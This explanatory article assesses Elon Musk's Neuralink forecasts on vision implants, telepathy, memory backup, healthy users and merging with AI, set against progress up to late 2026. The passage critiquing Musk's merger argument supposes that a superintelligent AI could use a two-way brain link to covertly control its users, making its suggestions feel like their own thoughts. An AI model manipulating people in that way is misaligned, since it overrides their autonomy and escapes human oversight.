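Neuralink will not be the first to put a vision implant into a person's brain. A team led by the Illinois Institute of Technology announced the third recipient of its cortical implant in October 2026. Like Neuralink's Blindsight, the implant bypasses the eyes and optic nerves, so it could in principle help people who have lost both, as long as their visual cortex still works.

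Science Corporation, co-founded by former Neuralink president Max Hodak, targets the retina instead. Its implant is for people with advanced macular degeneration, an eye disease that kills the light-sensing cells in the centre of the retina. The chip stimulates the retinal cells that survive, and the optic nerve carries the signal to the brain as usual. In July 2026 the company got clearance to sell the implant in Europe (Landymore, 2026, *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*).

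Stimulating the retina is easier because the eye and brain still do much of the processing, but it cannot help someone whose optic nerve no longer works. Blindsight is meant for a wider group, including people with no eyes. None of the three devices would help someone who is blind because a stroke or injury has destroyed the visual cortex.

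## Has it brought telepathy, memory backup or merging with AI?

Neuralink has delivered none of the three. Its Telepathy product links a brain to a computer, not to another brain, and none of its trials tests a memory device. People who use the implant to give an AI a task still do so in words. Most of the dates Musk gave for these promises are still in the future. The earliest of those is April 2027, for use by people without disabilities, and he will almost certainly miss it.

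### Why Musk wants people to merge with AI

Musk explained his reasons to the blogger Tim Urban, who published them in April 2017 in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. The argument has four steps:

1. AI will surpass human intelligence by a lot. If it is separate from people, they may not be able to control it or make sure that it serves their interests.
2. People already use phones and computers as extensions of their minds, but information leaves the brain slowly, through speech or two thumbs on a screen. An AI would find people "too slow to talk to" and would act without them.
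3. A fast enough link would make the AI feel like part of the person. It would relate to the cortex, which does most of our reasoning, roughly as the cortex relates to the limbic system, which produces emotions and urges. Nobody experiences those two as separate beings.
4. The link should therefore arrive before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), or at least not long after it.

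Musk also worried that a small group might monopolise AI. He wanted everyone who wished for an AI extension to have one, so that billions of people would have similar abilities. This part of the argument works only if adoption is very wide, because a fast implant for a rich minority would presumably concentrate power further.

Urban objected that even with a perfect interface, a computer would still think vastly faster than a person. Musk accepted that a faster link would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in a different direction.

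Musk's own figures show a large gap between human and AI communication speeds. *Elon Musk says a person with a Neuralink chip could beat a pro gamer* (Ma, 2024) reports that he compared a person's output of a few bits per second with an AI's terabits (trillions of bits) per second, and said that for the AI, communicating with a person would be "like talking to a tree". PC Gamer's *In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that 'hundreds of millions' of people will…* reports that he also suggested Neuralink could raise human output by three to six orders of magnitude, or more. Neuralink's best users manage about 10 bits per second. An increase of six orders of magnitude would bring that to 10 million bits per second, still 100,000 times slower than one terabit per second.

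The brain may not have much to send. Moran Cerf, a neuroscientist whom Urban consulted, estimated that humans think at about 30 bits per second, less than three times Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32. The two numbers measure different things, so the comparison is rough. But if Cerf is anywhere near right, the speed of conscious thought would limit even a perfect output link. The senses take in far more, but Musk's complaint was mainly about output.

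A faster link also does not by itself give the AI good goals. Musk's third step assumes that an AI which feels like part of a person will act in that person's interests. The cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and need each other to survive, but an AI in a data centre does not depend on its user in that way. Kahn, Vanian and Khan (2022), in *Elon Musk claims Neuralink’s brain implants will ‘save’ memories like photos*, point out that superintelligent machines could just as easily use a two-way link to control people. Users might not notice this control if the AI's suggestions felt like their own thoughts.

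"Directionally correct" seems a weak reply to all this, because there are other ways to make AI safer. Researchers can work on the AI's goals directly, and Musk himself had co-founded OpenAI in the hope of making AI development safer and more open. A more defensible claim, though a much smaller one than he made, is that a faster link would help people supervise AI systems that were already fairly safe.

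### Implants for people without disabilities

In April 2017, Musk told Urban that the technology was "about 8 to 10 years away" from being usable by people with no disability, which would be between April 2025 and April 2027. He said the timing depended heavily on when regulators gave approval and on how well the devices worked in patients.

With less than five months left, none of Neuralink's trials is open to healthy people. As Silverman notes, the company has tested the implant in people with serious neurological conditions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025) reported that other brain-implant companies were also testing only people whose conditions were severe enough to justify risky surgery.

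Neuralink's own target is now later than Musk's. In September 2025 its president, DJ Seo, told an audience in Seoul that he imagined a healthy person having the implant in about three or four years, according to dev.ua's *Elon Musk's Neuralink plans to convert thoughts into text*. In May 2026, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* still gave 2030 as the target for a chip in one "otherwise healthy person", which would be far from general use.

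Musk made the date depend on regulators, so by "usable" he evidently meant permitted use. On a very literal reading, the forecast could already be true, because the N1 reads the motor cortex, which works normally in able-bodied people, and one of them could probably use it today. His conditions do not make the forecast right either. The device works well in patients, and Neuralink itself does not expect US approval to sell it, even to paralysed people, before 2029.

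Other people made forecasts in 2017 that can be set beside his:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Usable by people without disabilities in 8 to 10 years | April 2025 to April 2027 | Deadline not yet reached, almost certain to be missed |
| Ramez Naam, a novelist with a background in software | The first non-medical implants might be 50 years away, and mass adoption further off | About 2067 | Open |
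| MIT Technology Review | Musk's timeline is "not going to happen" | April 2027 | Almost certainly right |

MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don't Believe It* mostly disputed Musk's date for telepathy, and accepted that nobody could rule out such technology forever. Its main reason was that opening a skull puts a life at risk, so using the implant in healthy people would require extraordinary evidence of safety. The magazine knew of only one healthy person who had received a brain implant, a scientist who had gone to Central America to experiment on himself and suffered life-threatening complications.

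Naam told Urban he hoped his own forecast was wrong, and it may well be. If Neuralink puts an implant in a healthy person in 2030, Musk's forecast will have been off by three years and Naam's by about 37, so Musk could miss his deadline and still have made the better forecast. This comparison slightly overstates Musk's accuracy, though, because he predicted more than a single volunteer.

### Telepathy

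In 2017 Musk described "consensual telepathy" between two people with implants. He argued that when we speak, we compress a thought into words, and the listener has to guess what was lost. His example was a bouquet of flowers, which you can picture clearly but need many words to describe. With two implants, one person could send the other the uncompressed concept, but only if the sender chose to.

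Neuralink's Telepathy product lets one person control computers, phones and robotic limbs, according to Tesla North. It doesn't connect that person to another brain. The speech implant comes closer to telepathy, but its output is ordinary language. Seo said the aim was "to go directly from brain to voice", Reuters reported in September 2025. Two people with speech implants could in principle converse silently by sending each other text, but they would still be compressing their thoughts into words, which Musk wanted to avoid.

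Sending a concept would take at least three further steps:

1. The first implant would have to read the concept. With movement, researchers can ask a user to try to move a hand and then see which neurons fire. A thought about your grandmother's kitchen involves many parts of the brain at once, and nobody else can check exactly what you were thinking. Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2022 that scientists did not know how to interpret the brain activity behind complex, conceptual thoughts.
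2. Software would have to translate it. Two people do not represent the same idea with the same neurons, so the sender's pattern would mean nothing in the recipient's brain.
3. The second implant would have to write it, probably to a great many neurons, and the recipient would have to experience the result as a thought and not as a twitch or a flash of light.

Even Tim Urban, who wrote very enthusiastically about the idea on Wait But Why, admitted that "we actually don't know how to talk to neurons". He compared existing decoders to a translation program that swaps words between two dictionaries without understanding either language. Translation software has improved enormously since then by learning from huge collections of human writing, much of it available in more than one language, but no similar collection of matching thoughts exists.

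Embury-Dennis (2020), in *Elon Musk predicts human language will be obsolete*, quotes Musk as saying on Joe Rogan's podcast in May 2020, "You wouldn't need to talk", although people might carry on "for sentimental reasons". Musk said they could also download a new language like a program. Asked how long the technology for this would take to develop, he said five to ten years, "if the development continues to accelerate".

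The headline said that language would be obsolete "in as little as five years". This used the early end of Musk's range and turned a best case for the technology into a forecast about how everyone would communicate. The later end, May 2030, has not yet passed. To meet that deadline, Neuralink would have to go from decoding words for a few patients to exchanging concepts between brains in about three and a half years. Its stated goal for that period is to put an implant in one healthy person.

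### Memory backup

Musk's first claims about memory were medical. In 2017 he told Urban that implants could help older people who could no longer remember their children's names. At the company event in 2020 he talked about saving and replaying memories, and in 2021 he compared the idea to returning to a saved point in a game. Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Musk "hopes" to do this one day, but according to the article's headline, he claimed the implants "will" do it.

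None of those statements had a deadline. Musk came closest to giving one in August 2024, when he talked about people uploading their memories to avoid losing them. PC Gamer reported him saying this would make us "some sort of futuristic cyborg" and was "10-15 years" away, or between 2034 and 2039.

Neuroscientists think the brain stores memories mostly by changing the strength of the connections between neurons, which may be spread over several regions. The N1's electrodes detect when neurons fire, not how strongly they are connected, so at best they could pick up traces of a memory while the person was recalling it. No existing device can measure the connections among roughly 100 billion neurons, as a true backup would require. Nor can any device restore a backup by changing those connections in a living brain without damaging other memories that depend on the same neurons.

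Urban also described an easier version, in which an implant would record what a person sees and hears and later play the signals back into the sensory parts of the brain. This would be more like watching a film than remembering. It would leave out what the person had thought at the time, and it could not recover anything from before the operation. A camera worn on the head can already do the recording, but the playback would require something far better than Blindsight.

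Improving a person's memory is more plausible than copying it. Urban mentions experiments in which stimulating certain neurons made rats learn two or three times faster. Something similar might help people with memory problems, without decoding any memories. But the N1 is not well suited to this because its electrodes sit near the surface of the cortex, and the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events, lies deep in the brain.

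None of Neuralink's human trials tests memory, and the company does not seem to have published any results on it.

### Beating professional gamers

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, Musk said Neuralink felt "pretty confident" that someone with an implant would outperform a professional gamer "in the next year or two", because their reaction time would be faster. The two years end in August 2026.

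The idea makes some sense because the electrodes detect a command in the motor cortex before it travels down the spinal cord and moves a finger, which could save a fraction of a second. But the software takes time to decode the signal, and a gamer still has to aim accurately. The implant also does not speed up noticing an opponent or deciding what to do.

Users have become better at games. By June 2025 two of them could control both joysticks at once in first-person shooters, according to TBPN Digest's *Neuralink co-founder DJ Seo* (2025), whereas Conley had at first needed his mouth for one joystick. On Neuralink's grid test, the best users match or slightly beat people with a mouse, but the test does not measure reaction time directly, and ordinary mouse users are not professional gamers. The forecast was probably wrong, since none of this shows that it came true and Neuralink would surely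 have publicised a win.

### Millions of users

Musk also predicted in 2024 that hundreds of millions of people would have Neuralink implants within "the next couple of decades". Late that year he guessed in a post that in 2030 there would be more than a million "augmented humans" and a combined input and output rate of more than a million bits per second. That rate is almost 90,000 times Neuralink's cursor record, though he did not explain how he would measure it.

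Neuralink had just over 30 users in November 2026. That number would have to double about every three months to reach a million by the end of 2030, or about every nine months to reach 200 million by 2044. At its growth rate so far in 2026, it would double in roughly a year and a half.

The longer forecast cannot be ruled out, since a product might spread quickly if it went on general sale. The guess for 2030 contradicts Neuralink's plans. In its 2025 investor documents, the company projected 20,000 operations a year by 2031, and at that rate a million operations would take 50 years.

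It is also hard to reconcile with what Musk told Fridman a few months earlier. He said Neuralink might offer augmentation to people without neurological problems once thousands of patients had used the implants for years and the risks had proved low. Neuralink does not expect to reach 2,000 operations a year until 2029, so under that condition general augmentation would have to wait until well into the 2030s.

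### Is anyone merging with AI yet?

The nearest thing so far is a demonstration from autumn 2026. Губайловский reported in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* ("Elon Musk's company Neuralink showed control of the AI agent Grok by thought") that a participant in the speech trial used his implant to call up Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, and give it a task. He also phoned his wife using a synthetic voice. Euronews' headline was *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* ("Elon Musk's brain chip company Neuralink connected a human brain to Grok", 2026).

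That is true in the sense that a keyboard connects a typist's brain to a chatbot. For a man who has lost his speech, this greatly improves what he can do. But giving Grok a task is offloading, and in 2017 Musk said that a merged AI would not be something "you offload to", because "it's you". Vance likewise writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the implant only lets him control a computer.

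The demonstration also slightly weakens the second step of Musk's argument. An AI agent can carry out a long task from one short instruction, so a person with a slow link can still get a lot done. MIT Technology Review described an early form of this in 2017. Brain-controlled typing worked better when the computer completed the word, and a robotic arm needed less guidance if it could already move on its own. As AI gets better at predicting what people want, they need less bandwidth to use it. Keeping control of it is a separate problem, and more bandwidth may not solve it.

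Musk's aim does not seem to have changed. Vance reports that he still thinks humans and machines will become one, although in May 2026 he emphasized medical uses and called restoring movement and sight "Jesus-level technologies". He has never given a firm date for the merger. His 2024 remark about cyborgs suggests 2034 to 2039, and the predicted date for the first healthy user has slipped from 2027 at the latest to 2030. On those dates, the link will arrive in time for the fourth step of his argument only if superintelligence takes until about the mid-2030s or longer.
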